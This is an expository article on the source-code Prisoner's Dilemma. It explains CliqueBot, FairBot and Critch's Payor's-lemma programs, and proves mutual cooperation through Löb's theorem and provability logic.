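# Provable cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma: programs that read each other's code and reason with provability logic

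## The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that read each other's code

The source-code Prisoner's Dilemma is a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma between two computer programs, each of which receives the other's source code before it moves. Two people write the programs and collect the payoffs, but they can't intervene after submitting them. Standard game theory predicts that ordinary players who meet only once will both defect, but mutual cooperation can be stable between programs that read each other's code. One way to achieve it uses mathematical logic. Each program looks for a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. This works, even though each program seems to be waiting for the other, because of theorems about formal systems that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 and Martin Löb in 1955.

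### The game and the case for defecting

Each player chooses C (cooperate) or D (defect). Each cell in the table below gives the row player's payoff first and the column player's payoff second.

| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row plays D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is one unit better in both cases, so it strictly dominates cooperating, and the same is true for Column. Yet if both players defect, they get 1 each, while they would get 2 each if both cooperated.

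Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, considers dominance the most powerful argument for D and gives two others. The first is that D guarantees a payoff of at least 1, while C might bring 0. The second is that mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, describes the temptation to switch from C to D as a trade in which a player destroys two units of the opponent's payoff to gain one. These arguments assume that the payoffs include everything the players care about. If defecting also harmed a player's reputation and the table left that out, the players would be in a different game.

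### From symmetry to source code

People have nonetheless argued for cooperating in a single play. Anatol Rapoport made the best-known argument in 1966. He argued that both players are fully rational, know this about each other, and face the same problem, so Column will reach the same conclusion as Row. That leaves only mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and mutual cooperation is better for both. Douglas Hofstadter took up this argument in *Scientific American* in 1983 under the name "superrationality". He also ran a tournament of the game, in which most players defected, according to Howard.

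The weak point of Rapoport's argument is its premise that the two players' choices must match. This is a very strong assumption about the opponent, which the dominance argument does not need, and it is hard to see how a real player could know that it holds. Hofstadter thought it was enough to know that the players had similar mental abilities, but *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls that claim controversial within decision theory. A program that has its opponent's source code can examine the opponent's whole decision procedure, so it need not assume that the opponent is rational, similar to itself or anything else.

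The game theorist Ken Binmore proposed this setting in the 1980s. He modelled players as Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and let them exchange their Gödel numbers (numbers that encode a program's full text) before play. Howard credits him with the image of players with their Gödel numbers written on their foreheads. Binmore nevertheless rejected cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational. He argued that a rational player must be able to deal with opponents who reason differently from itself, including having "the capacity to exploit bad play by the opponents".

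In an unpublished 1984 paper, Preston McAfee described a program that cooperates with copies of itself and never cooperates with a defector. Howard also described such a program, and learned of McAfee's paper only as his own was going to press. Canning (1992), in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, studied games between algorithms that are common knowledge and showed that rational play is possible on a suitable class of games against rational opponents. Such play results in a Nash equilibrium, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma can only mean mutual defection. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, rediscovered the self-recognising program and gave the subject its central definition.

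### Program equilibrium

Tennenholtz started from John von Neumann's remark that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Choosing a program is therefore itself a move in a larger game. Write U₁(p, q) and U₂(p, q) for the payoffs to Row and Column when Row submits program p and Column submits program q. The pair (p, q) is a *program equilibrium* if neither player gains by submitting a different program, that is, if there is no program p′ with U₁(p′, q) > U₁(p, q) and no program q′ with U₂(p, q′) > U₂(p, q). A program equilibrium is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs, but the moves that the programs make need not be a Nash equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

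The definition needs a fixed set of admissible programs. Tennenholtz used a simple language without loops, in which every program halts, and noted that a richer language would need the added requirement that a program reach a move whatever the opponent's program is. Restricting players to programs also avoids a contradiction. Wärneryd (2009), in *Observable Strategies*, proved that no game can exist in which players observe each other's strategies completely and may respond to them in every logically possible way. Suppose there were a set S of all such strategies, each one a rule that assigns C or D to every member of S. Define a new rule that answers each strategy s with the opposite of what s does when it meets itself. The new rule differs from each s in its response to s, so S did not contain all the strategies. Programs avoid this contradiction because not every rule is a program. An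 attempt to code the new rule would run the opponent on the opponent's own text and then do the reverse. Given its own text, this program would have to run itself on its own text again and again without reaching a move, so the requirement to halt excludes it.

Two trivial programs serve as test cases from here on. CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects, whatever code they read. A pair of DefectBots is a program equilibrium, since no player can get more than 1 against DefectBot. A pair of CooperateBots is not, because either player could get 3 by switching to DefectBot.

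### CliqueBot and its brittleness

The program that McAfee, Howard and Tennenholtz each described now goes by the name CliqueBot:

```
CliqueBot(opponent):
    if opponent = CliqueBot then return C
    else return D
```

The test in the first line compares two texts character by character. When two CliqueBots meet, the texts match, both cooperate, and each player gets 2. If one player submits any other text, the remaining CliqueBot defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium with full cooperation. CliqueBot is also *unexploitable*, the term Barasz and colleagues use for a program that never cooperates while its opponent defects.

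Howard compared the two strategies in an imaginary tournament of five CliqueBots and five DefectBots in which each program plays every other program once. Each DefectBot ends with 9 points, one from each of nine games of mutual defection. Each CliqueBot ends with 13, two from each of the four games against its copies and one from each of the five games against DefectBots.

Such a program can exist, even though it seems to need a complete copy of its own text plus further instructions. Howard showed how to write one with an algorithm in English and a program in BASIC. The BASIC program has eighteen lines of instructions, the same eighteen lines stored as data, and a closing line. It goes through the stored lines twice, checking first that the opponent's text begins with those lines as instructions, and then that it continues with those lines as data. Only a text that passes both checks and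 ends with the same closing line is the same program. Programmers call a program that reproduces its own text in this way a quine, and the technique quining.

CliqueBot's requirement of an exact textual match makes it safe but also fragile. If a copy differs from the original only by an added comment, which doesn't affect what the program does, the original defects against it. The altered copy's move depends on the text it checks for. If the programmer has updated that text to include the comment, the original doesn't match it, so the copy also defects and both players get 1. If the programmer has forgotten to update it, the original still matches, so the copy cooperates and its owner gets 0. Howard makes the same point with a few extra spaces, and Critch with one program in C++ and another in Python. Barasz and colleagues expect a population of such programs to split into cliques that defect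 against each other despite having no substantive differences.

Tennenholtz extended the construction beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma. Every player submits the same text, which assigns each player a part and specifies how the others will punish anyone whose text differs. The players can then reach, in some program equilibrium, any outcome they could produce by choosing their moves independently, possibly at random, provided it gives each player at least the payoff the others could hold that player down to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that minimum is 1, so in one program equilibrium Row always cooperates and Column cooperates three times out of four, for average payoffs of 1.5 and 2.25. Mutual cooperation is therefore only one of many possible equilibrium outcomes. All these equilibria share CliqueBot's weakness, since the players must agree on the text in advance.

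Early proposals tried to let a program cooperate with more than exact copies of itself. Howard suggested comparing only the subroutine that a program uses for this game, so that two otherwise very different programs could still recognise each other. A program could also be given a list of approved texts, but Barasz and colleagues object that somebody must then decide outside the game who belongs on the list. Nakayama, in *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma*, built a program that cooperates with an infinite family of programs. The construction starts from a finite set of redundant instructions, which have no effect on any others. Two programs are kin if both come from a common ancestor by adding such instructions at the end. A computer can always determine whether two texts are kin, because the additions only make a program longer, which leaves finitely many possible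 ancestors to check. These additions therefore no longer prevent cooperation, but rewriting a program in another programming language still does, as does belonging to another family.

Nakayama also explained why this method cannot extend cooperation to every program that behaves the same way. Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they compute the same function. A test can still decide this for many opponents, and the program can defect against the rest.

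### Why running the opponent fails

The natural way to predict an opponent's behaviour from its code is to run it. Suppose program A runs the opponent with A's own code as input, then copies its move. This works well in simple cases, since A cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot, however they are coded.

Now suppose A plays against a program B of the same design. A runs B on A's code to find B's move. B starts by running A on B's code, which starts by running B on A's code, and so on. Each simulation needs the result of the next, so the simulations never end and neither program ever makes a move.

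Howard noticed this regress and proposed that every program must answer within a set number of steps. Time limits do end the computation, but they end it in defection. Suppose each program simulates its opponent for N steps, defects if it has no answer by then, and otherwise copies the answer. To simulate N steps takes at least N steps, so when two such programs meet, each reaches its cut-off before the other has answered, and both defect. A larger allowance on one side changes nothing. The program with the smaller allowance still runs out of time and defects, while the other predicts the defection correctly and copies it. (A program that now and then cooperates at random, without looking, can bring the regress to an end; the copiers described here cannot.)

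### What arithmetic can express about programs

A proof can establish what a program does without anyone running it. For example, if a program spends a billion steps on an irrelevant calculation and then cooperates whatever the result, a few lines of reasoning can show that it cooperates. FairBot, the central program in this subject, relies on such reasoning. It cooperates if and only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it.

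A *formal system* consists of axioms and rules of inference, stated precisely enough that a computer can check whether a given text is a proof. The usual choice here is Peano Arithmetic, or PA, the standard axiom system for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its axioms cover zero, the step from each number to the next, addition, multiplication and mathematical induction. A proof in PA is a finite list of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. "PA proves p" means that there is such a list whose last line is p.

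PA's sentences are about numbers, so claims about programs have to be encoded. *Gödel numbering* makes this possible by assigning a number to every text in a fixed, computable way that also lets one recover the text from the number. Programs, formulas and proofs are all texts, so all of them have numbers. A claim about a program's move then becomes a claim about numbers, and [X(Y) = C] is the arithmetical sentence for "X cooperates with Y". PA can prove the result of any computation that halts. If X halts on Y's code and cooperates, PA proves [X(Y) = C], with a proof that amounts to a record of the run. For instance, PA proves [CliqueBot(DefectBot) = D] with a proof that records the comparison of the two programs' texts and the mismatch between them.

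Barasz and colleagues define the players as formulas of arithmetic with one blank. X cooperates with Y if putting Y's Gödel number into X's blank gives a sentence that is true of the natural numbers, and defects if the sentence is false. A player's move can therefore depend on whether a proof of any length exists, which no program that must halt could settle by searching. This makes the formulas easier to reason about, while runnable programs need a limit on the length of the proofs they try.

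Players that refer to their own code need a guarantee that such self-reference is legitimate. In arithmetic the guarantee is the *diagonal lemma*: for every formula F with one blank there is a sentence ψ such that PA proves

ψ ↔ F(⌜ψ⌝),

where ⌜ψ⌝ stands for the Gödel number of ψ. So ψ is true exactly when its own number has the property F. The construction is short. Let e be the function that takes the number of a formula θ with one blank and returns the number of the sentence one gets by putting θ's own number into that blank. This function is computable, so arithmetic can express it. Let β(n) be the formula F(e(n)), and let ψ be β(⌜β⌝). By the definition of β, the sentence ψ is equivalent to F(e(⌜β⌝)), and e(⌜β⌝) is the number of β(⌜β⌝), which is ψ itself. Howard's BASIC program uses the same trick, a set of instructions applied to its own quotation.

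The counterpart for programs is *Kleene's recursion theorem*. For any computable function f of two inputs, there is a program, numbered e, that does on input x whatever f does on the pair (e, x). We can therefore write a program as if its own number were given to it as an input. CliqueBot is the program we get when f returns C if its two inputs are equal and D if they differ.

Proofs also have Gödel numbers, and a computer can check whether a number m encodes a proof of p. Arithmetic can therefore express this property, and the *provability sentence* □p abbreviates "there is a number m that encodes a proof of p in PA". The sentence [X(Y) = C] is true if X cooperates with Y, while □[X(Y) = C] is true if PA has a proof that X cooperates with Y. When PA proves p, it can also verify that proof line by line, so it proves □p too. But no finite amount of checking can show that p has no proof, because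 there are infinitely many numbers to check.

A program that acts on proofs can be misled if the formal system it uses proves false sentences. A formal system is *consistent* if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and *sound* if it proves only true sentences. Soundness is the stronger property. For example, a player that searches through all proofs in PA and cooperates as soon as it finds a proof that 0 = 1 will never cooperate, assuming PA is sound. If we add to PA the axiom that PA is inconsistent, the enlarged system falsely proves that this player eventually cooperates, yet the system is consistent by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. When both programs are certain to halt, consistency is enough to prevent such mistakes, because PA proves the move that the opponent really makes, so no consistent extension of PA can prove the opposite one. For players whose moves depend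 on unlimited searches, one has to assume soundness.

*Gödel's second incompleteness theorem* holds that PA, if it is consistent, cannot prove that it is. Write ⊥ for a fixed contradiction such as 0 = 1. The sentence ¬□⊥, "there is no proof of a contradiction", then expresses the consistency of PA, and the theorem is that PA does not prove it. One can derive this from the behaviour of a contrary player G that ignores its opponent and cooperates exactly when PA has no proof that G cooperates. The diagonal lemma guarantees that G exists. Suppose PA proved that G cooperates. Then PA would also prove that there is such a proof, and hence, by the definition of G, that G defects, which is a contradiction. So if PA is consistent, it has no proof that G cooperates, and for that very reason G does cooperate. Every step of this argument goes through inside PA. PA therefore proves "if PA is consistent,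 G cooperates". If PA also proved its own consistency, it would prove that G cooperates, and that leads straight back to the contradiction. (The same theorem explains the enlarged system of the previous paragraph. PA together with the axiom "PA is inconsistent" could only yield a contradiction if PA had already proved its own consistency.)

The theorem limits what PA can prove even about DefectBot. PA easily proves that DefectBot defects against every X, but it cannot prove the true sentence ¬□[DefectBot(X) = C], which means that PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so if even one sentence has no proof in PA, then PA is consistent. This reasoning can be carried out within PA, so a proof of ¬□[DefectBot(X) = C] would give PA a proof of its own consistency. The same argument applies to any other sentence, so PA never proves that a sentence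 has no proof in PA. The system PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, does prove ¬□[DefectBot(X) = C]. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so a proof that it cooperates would make PA inconsistent, and the extra axiom rules that out.

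## Why two programs that each wait for a proof both cooperate

FairBot replaces CliqueBot's comparison of texts with a search for a proof:

```
FairBot(opponent):
    if PA proves [opponent(FairBot) = C] then return C
    else return D
```

The first line refers to FairBot itself, which the diagonal lemma allows. Because the search covers proofs of every length, *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues) treats FairBot as a program with access to an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether PA proves a given sentence. Two copies of a version that limits proof length make the same moves as two FairBots once the limit is large enough.

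FairBot's moves against simple programs are easy to work out. PA has a very short proof that CooperateBot cooperates, so FairBot cooperates with it and FairBot's owner gets 2, although defecting would have earned 3. PA also proves that DefectBot defects. If PA is consistent, FairBot therefore finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates, so it defects. CliqueBot defects because FairBot's text differs from its own, so FairBot defects against CliqueBot too. None of these opponents' moves depends on what PA can prove about FairBot, but the move of FairBot's own copy does.

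### Two outcomes that both look consistent

Let p be the sentence [FairBot(FairBot) = C]. By definition, FairBot cooperates with its copy if and only if PA proves p. If PA proves p, each copy finds the proof and cooperates, so p is true. If PA doesn't prove p, neither copy finds a proof and both defect, so p is false. Both cases are consistent with PA proving only true sentences, so the definition of FairBot seems to allow either outcome.

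Most people expect the two programs to defect. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes an informal poll of audiences totalling around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, using a version of FairBot with a limit on proof length. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% guessed that the search would reach that limit and the program would defect. Their guesses weren't independent, because they had just talked to each other, but the error is clearly common.

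Each argument for the guess wrongly assumes that p has no short proof. The most common reason, according to Critch and colleagues, is that people think the proof would have to be infinitely long. To cooperate, one program must prove that the other proves that the first proves, and so on, which no finite text could contain. Some people look for a simpler case to start from, like the last round of a repeated game. A one-shot game has no such case, so they conclude that the question has no short answer, and without a short proof both programs defect. Others think that cooperation and defection are both possible answers, but a program with a limited search is deterministic and must halt, so it makes one definite move, which is D unless there is a proof.

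### Löb's theorem

The theorem that provides the proof came out of a question in pure logic. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked what follows about a sentence that is equivalent to its own provability. Löb answered him three years later, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts. *Löb's theorem* is the following statement about any sentence p:

If PA proves □p → p, then PA proves p.

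The sentence □p → p means "if p has a proof, then p". By Löb's theorem, PA proves this sentence only when it also proves p, even though anyone who trusts PA will accept the sentence for every p. For example, let p be the contradiction ⊥. Then □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the consistency of PA. In this case Löb's theorem gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that PA proves its own consistency only if it also proves a contradiction.

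The proof needs the diagonal lemma and three facts about □, which Löb formulated in the same paper. Logicians call them the *derivability conditions*:

- **D1.** If PA proves A, then PA proves □A. A computer can check the proof of A, and PA can reproduce that check.
- **D2.** PA proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). If we have a proof of A → B and a proof of A, we can write one after the other and add B as a last line.
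- **D3.** PA proves □A → □□A. This is D1 again, but now as a theorem of PA.

Suppose PA proves □p → p. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence ψ equivalent to "if ψ has a proof, then p". PA proves every line of the following table.

| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ ↔ (□ψ → p) | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | ψ → (□ψ → p) | half of line 1 |
| 3 | □(ψ → (□ψ → p)) | D1 applied to line 2 |
| 4 | □ψ → □(□ψ → p) | D2 applied to line 3 |
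| 5 | □(□ψ → p) → (□□ψ → □p) | D2 |
| 6 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □p) | lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □ψ → □□ψ | D3 |
| 8 | □ψ → □p | lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | □p → p | the assumption |
| 10 | □ψ → p | lines 8 and 9 |
| 11 | ψ | line 10 and the other half of line 1 |
| 12 | □ψ | D1 applied to line 11 |
| 13 | p | lines 10 and 12 |

Lines 1 to 8 hold for every sentence p and establish that if ψ has a proof, so does p. We use the assumption only at line 9, to get from a proof of p to p itself. Line 10 is therefore "if ψ has a proof, then p", which is equivalent to ψ, so we have proved ψ. Since ψ has a proof, p follows.

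This argument is close to Curry's paradox, which derives any sentence p from the sentence "if this sentence is true, then p". Löb's argument uses provability instead of truth, and the step from "p is provable" to p needs justification. The argument therefore proves p only when PA proves □p → p, and it causes no contradiction.

### FairBot against its copy

Let p again be the sentence [FairBot(FairBot) = C]. FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that its opponent cooperates. Here the opponent is a copy of FairBot, so FairBot cooperates if there is a proof of p. PA can verify this from the code, so PA proves □p → p. By Löb's theorem, PA proves p. Each copy therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

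The last step doesn't require PA to be sound. Once there is a proof of p, FairBot's own instructions make it cooperate.

For this p, the sentence ψ is equivalent to "if ψ has a proof, then FairBot cooperates with its copy". Critch and colleagues retell the proof roughly as follows. A proof of ψ would lead to a proof that the programs cooperate, and finding that second proof would make them cooperate. So if ψ has a proof, they cooperate, which is what ψ means. This proves ψ, so they do cooperate. Critch and colleagues admit that this may leave a reader unsatisfied, because ψ is abstract and hard to connect with anything the programs do.

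The proof avoids an infinite regress because it refers to proofs only through sentences such as □ψ and □□ψ, which have a fixed, finite length, so one program's reasoning never has to be written out inside the other's. The diagonal lemma lets ψ refer to itself without containing a copy of itself. The table has thirteen lines, but a full proof in PA would need many more to justify D2 and D3, though still a finite number.

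The proof also doesn't use the last line of FairBot's code, which makes FairBot defect if the search fails. It relies only on the fact that FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof. The last line protects FairBot against other opponents.

### Two FairBots with different code

In a match between exact copies, one sentence describes both players' moves. Barasz and colleagues call this "a tidy logical accident" and give a second proof that doesn't depend on it. Suppose one programmer writes FairBot₁ in C++ and another writes FairBot₂ in Python. Let A be the sentence [FairBot₁(FairBot₂) = C] and B the sentence [FairBot₂(FairBot₁) = C]. FairBot₁ cooperates if it finds a proof of B, and FairBot₂ cooperates if it finds a proof of A. PA can verify both facts from the code, and the rest follows:

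| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (□B → A) ∧ (□A → B) | the code of the two programs |
| 2 | (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B) | line 1 |
| 3 | □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B) | D1 and D2 |
| 4 | □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B) | lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | A ∧ B | Löb's theorem applied to line 4 |

Line 3 holds because a proof of "A and B" can be turned into a proof of A, or of B, with a little more logic. Line 4 is the condition of Löb's theorem for the single sentence "both programs cooperate". Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, uses that sentence from the start, even when the programs are identical copies. Levine still finds the theorem "deeply surprising", because asking whether there could be a proof seems to give no way to start constructing one.

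This argument doesn't require the two programs to have the same text. An extra comment, another programming language or a different Gödel numbering would stop two CliqueBots from cooperating, but it doesn't affect this argument. The programs can even search for proofs from different axioms, within limits. However, PA must be able to prove line 1. If a FairBot's code is so tangled that PA can't prove what it does on finding a proof, the argument doesn't guarantee cooperation.

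### Why the programs don't both defect

The definition of FairBot makes p equivalent to □p, which alone would allow both sentences to be true or both to be false. But the axioms of PA determine whether p has a proof, and Löb's theorem shows that it does, so both sentences are true.

Two FairBots cooperate because the two possibilities are less symmetrical than they looked. Barasz and colleagues point to what they call the "positive criterion for action". FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof of cooperation, which gives us □p → p. It has no matching instruction to defect when it finds a proof of defection, and defects only when it finds no proof of cooperation.

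Proving defection by Löb's theorem would require PA to prove □¬p → ¬p, that is, "if there is a proof that FairBot defects, then FairBot defects". This would follow if a proof of defection ruled out a proof of cooperation, but it does so only if PA is consistent. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove both sentences, and FairBot would find the proof of cooperation and cooperate. PA cannot prove its own consistency, so this argument cannot be carried out in PA. Barasz and colleagues give the same explanation for the asymmetry between cooperation and defection in a forum post about their paper.

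Gödel's second incompleteness theorem also gives a direct argument against mutual defection. If PA with any extra axiom is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency. Let p be the statement that FairBot cooperates with its copy, and let PA* be PA plus the axiom that FairBot defects against its copy. FairBot defects only if PA has no proof of p, so PA* proves that PA has no proof of p. If PA* were inconsistent, the extra axiom would contradict PA, so PA would prove p. PA* also proves this implication, so it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, PA* must then be inconsistent, so PA proves that FairBot cooperates.

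Reversing FairBot's instructions reverses the outcome, as we would expect if the asymmetry comes from the kind of proof that triggers an action. Critch and colleagues describe a program called CUPOD, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", which defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects and otherwise cooperates. They proved that two copies of CUPOD defect against each other when the limit on proof length is large enough, even though each cooperates by default. The argument is the same one that shows two copies of FairBot cooperate, with C and D exchanged.

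### Gödel's sentence, Henkin's sentence and FairBot's

Barasz and colleagues write FairBot's rule against any opponent X as an equivalence:

[FairBot(X) = C] ↔ □[X(FairBot) = C].

If X is FairBot, both sides of the rule contain the same sentence p, "FairBot cooperates with FairBot," and the rule becomes p ↔ □p. Henkin asked about this kind of sentence in 1952. It differs by one negation from Gödel's sentence, which is equivalent to its own unprovability.

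| Sentence | Equivalence | Does PA prove it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel's | g ↔ ¬□g | No, and PA doesn't prove its negation either | Yes |
| Henkin's | h ↔ □h | Yes | Yes |
| FairBot's | p ↔ □p | Yes | Yes |

The contrary player G of the previous section is a player version of Gödel's sentence g, because G cooperates exactly when PA has no proof that G cooperates. The argument about G also applies to g. If PA is consistent, it can't prove g, so g is true. If PA is also sound, it can't prove ¬g either, because a sound system proves no false sentences.

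Half of the equivalence is □h → h, so PA proves h by Löb's theorem. The same argument shows that two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other.

If PA proves that a sentence is equivalent to its own provability, then PA also proves the sentence, however we construct it. So the match can't go either way. Readers who expect that it could are probably thinking of truth instead of provability, because "this sentence is true" could be true or false, and nothing determines which.

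### Why no opponent can exploit FairBot

If PA is sound, FairBot is unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates while its opponent defects. FairBot cooperates with an opponent X only if PA proves [X(FairBot) = C]. A sound system proves only true sentences, so whenever FairBot cooperates with X, X also cooperates with FairBot.

Levine assumes a little less, that PA proves only true facts about the outputs of these programs. Some assumption of this kind is necessary. PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent" falsely proves that the player searching for a proof of 0 = 1 cooperates, so a FairBot that used this system would cooperate with that player and get 0.

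PA can prove very little about FairBot's safety. Let x be the sentence [X(FairBot) = C]. FairBot cooperates with X exactly when □x is true, so the claim that X doesn't exploit FairBot is □x → x. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this only if it proves x, which says that X cooperates with FairBot. PA can't even prove that FairBot is safe against DefectBot. We can be confident that it is safe only because we trust that PA's theorems are true, and PA has no axiom stating that they are.

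Two FairBots also form a program equilibrium. If both players submit FairBot, each gets 2. A player could get 3 only by submitting a program that defects while FairBot cooperates, and no such program exists. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) gives the corresponding result for the version of FairBot with a limited proof search, called DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation").

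### Where the idea came from

Vladimir Slepnev was the first to prove that such programs cooperate. He presented an early version in a forum post, *AI cooperation in practice*, which commenters on other posts were linking to by August 2010. The post opens with a puzzle about a single program that searches all proofs up to some enormous length. If it finds a proof that it returns 1, it returns 1, and otherwise it returns 0. Slepnev answered that it returns 1, by essentially the argument for Henkin's sentence.

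Slepnev's second puzzle has two programs, A and B, and returning 1 means cooperating. Each program looks for a proof that A and B return the same value, and returns 1 if it finds one. A proof that both return 1 would also prove that they return the same value, so both would return 1. Löb's theorem then applies just as it does to FairBot. Slepnev wrote that he had studied the subject for only four days and that his proof was probably wrong or incomplete. He later thanked the readers who had checked it.

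One reader objected that the rule "cooperate if our moves match" makes no sense against a program that always defects. If A defects, the moves match, so A should cooperate, but then they no longer match. Slepnev replied that A defects. A would cooperate only if it found a proof that the moves match, but its cooperation would then make them differ, so the proof would have a false conclusion. The moves do match when A defects, but A can't use this argument to prove it, because the argument assumes that A's proof checker is correct.

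Another reader suggested that A should cooperate even if its search fails, arguing that B's search must then have failed too, so the two moves would match anyway. Slepnev pointed out that this version of A would cooperate with every program, including those that always defect.

Another post, "Loebian cooperation, version 2", followed in May 2012. LaVictoire and colleagues date Slepnev's unpublished draft with the proof to the same year. In 2014, Barasz and colleagues reproduced the proof with his permission, gave FairBot its name and added the proof for two differently written programs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) presents proofs about programs with limited searches in Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. It also cites an earlier Lean project by Berns, which covers the 2014 paper's programs with unlimited searches.

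## A proof of cooperation that does not use Löb's theorem

The proof of Löb's theorem depends on a sentence ψ. Critch and colleagues were dissatisfied with ψ, and in 2022 they asked whether the theorem could be proved without it. They conjectured that a proof of C could refer to itself directly, beginning "This proof is a proof of C". *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2023) avoids ψ in a different way. Its programs still act on proofs, but they try to prove a different sentence, and cooperation then follows from a lemma due to James Payor, which takes six lines to prove. This doesn't settle the 2022 conjecture, because the lemma replaces Löb's theorem rather than giving a new proof of it.

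### Payor's lemma

*Payor's lemma* is the following statement about any sentence x:

If PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x.

In words, the assumption is "if PA proves that x holds whenever x has a proof, then x holds".

The proof needs only two of the three derivability conditions, D1 (*necessitation*) and D2 (*distribution*). PA proves every line of the table.

| Line | Sentence | Reason |
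|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | true whatever x and □x are |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | necessitation applied to line 1, then distribution |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | the assumption |
| 4 | □x → x | lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □(□x → x) | necessitation applied to line 4 |
| 6 | x | lines 3 and 5 |

Line 4 is the premise of Löb's theorem, so we could apply the theorem there. Payor's proof instead uses the assumption a second time. It doesn't use ψ or D3, the principle □x → □□x. Kumar (2023), in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, points out that the lemma therefore holds in K, the weakest of the standard modal logics.

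Payor's lemma needs a stronger assumption than Löb's theorem, which derives x from □x → x alone. Payor's lemma therefore follows from Löb's theorem, but the converse needs more than the three derivability conditions. To see why, suppose we read □x as simply "x". All three conditions hold, but □x → x now means "if x, then x", which is true even when x is false, so the conditions alone can't take us from it to x. Payor's assumption becomes "if (if x, then x), then x", which is true only when x is, so his lemma still holds. Löb's proof fails under this reading because it needs a sentence ψ equivalent to "if ψ, then x", and no such sentence exists when x is false.

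Critch's *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023) puts the proof into words by letting x be "everyone in the group cooperates". Here, a group is *trustworthy* if it will cooperate once it has verified that it will. Assume that the group cooperates if it verifies that it is trustworthy. If the group has verified that it will cooperate, it has also verified that it is trustworthy (line 2), so it cooperates. The group is therefore trustworthy (line 4). Since we have proved this, the group can verify it too (line 5), and so it cooperates.

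The word "trustworthy" makes the condition sound better than it is. A commenter on Abram Demski's *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) notes that when x is bad, acting on □x → x is harmful fatalism. The lemma also holds when x is "everyone defects".

### Programs that check the group first

Critch's programs meet the lemma's assumption by design. He gave them no name, so call the program Member:

```
Member(group):
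    let E = "every program in the group cooperates"
    if PA proves (□E → E) then return C
    else return D
```

We start with two players. Let A be the sentence that the first Member cooperates and B the sentence that the second does, so that E is A ∧ B. PA can verify lines 1 and 2 from the two programs' code.

| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □(□E → E) → A | the first program's code |
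| 2 | □(□E → E) → B | the second program's code |
| 3 | □(□E → E) → E | lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | E | Payor's lemma applied to line 3 |

Both programs therefore cooperate. We don't have to trust PA to conclude this, because the proof of the lemma includes a proof of □E → E, the sentence each program searches for. Each search therefore succeeds, and the program's code then makes it cooperate. As with FairBot, the two programs don't need identical source code.

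With n players, E is the conjunction of n sentences, and the code supplies n implications instead of two. These combine into the same line 3, and the lemma applies as before. Critch states the theorem for three programs and lets each search for proofs in its own system, provided that system extends PA. □E then means that E is provable in all three systems. This joint provability still obeys necessitation and distribution, which is all the lemma needs. Critch also mentions other strategies that make three programs cooperate, but with those the first program has to reason about what the second can prove about what the third can prove, and the proof is longer.

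A single DefectBot in the group makes every Member defect. PA proves that E is false in this case, so if PA also proved □E → E, it would prove that E is unprovable. If PA is consistent, it can't prove that any sentence is unprovable, so each Member fails to find its proof and defects. A CooperateBot in the group doesn't prevent cooperation, because PA proves that it cooperates and line 3 still holds.

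### What changes from FairBot

FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates, while Member searches for a proof that if cooperation is provable, then it happens. The table compares the proofs that two copies of each program cooperate with each other.

| | FairBot | Member |
|---|---|---|
| PA learns from the code | □E → E | □(□E → E) → E |
| Result applied | Löb's theorem | Payor's lemma |
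| Necessitation and distribution | needed | needed |
| □x → □□x | needed | not needed |
| Diagonal sentence ψ | needed | not needed |
| Program refers to its own code | yes | yes |

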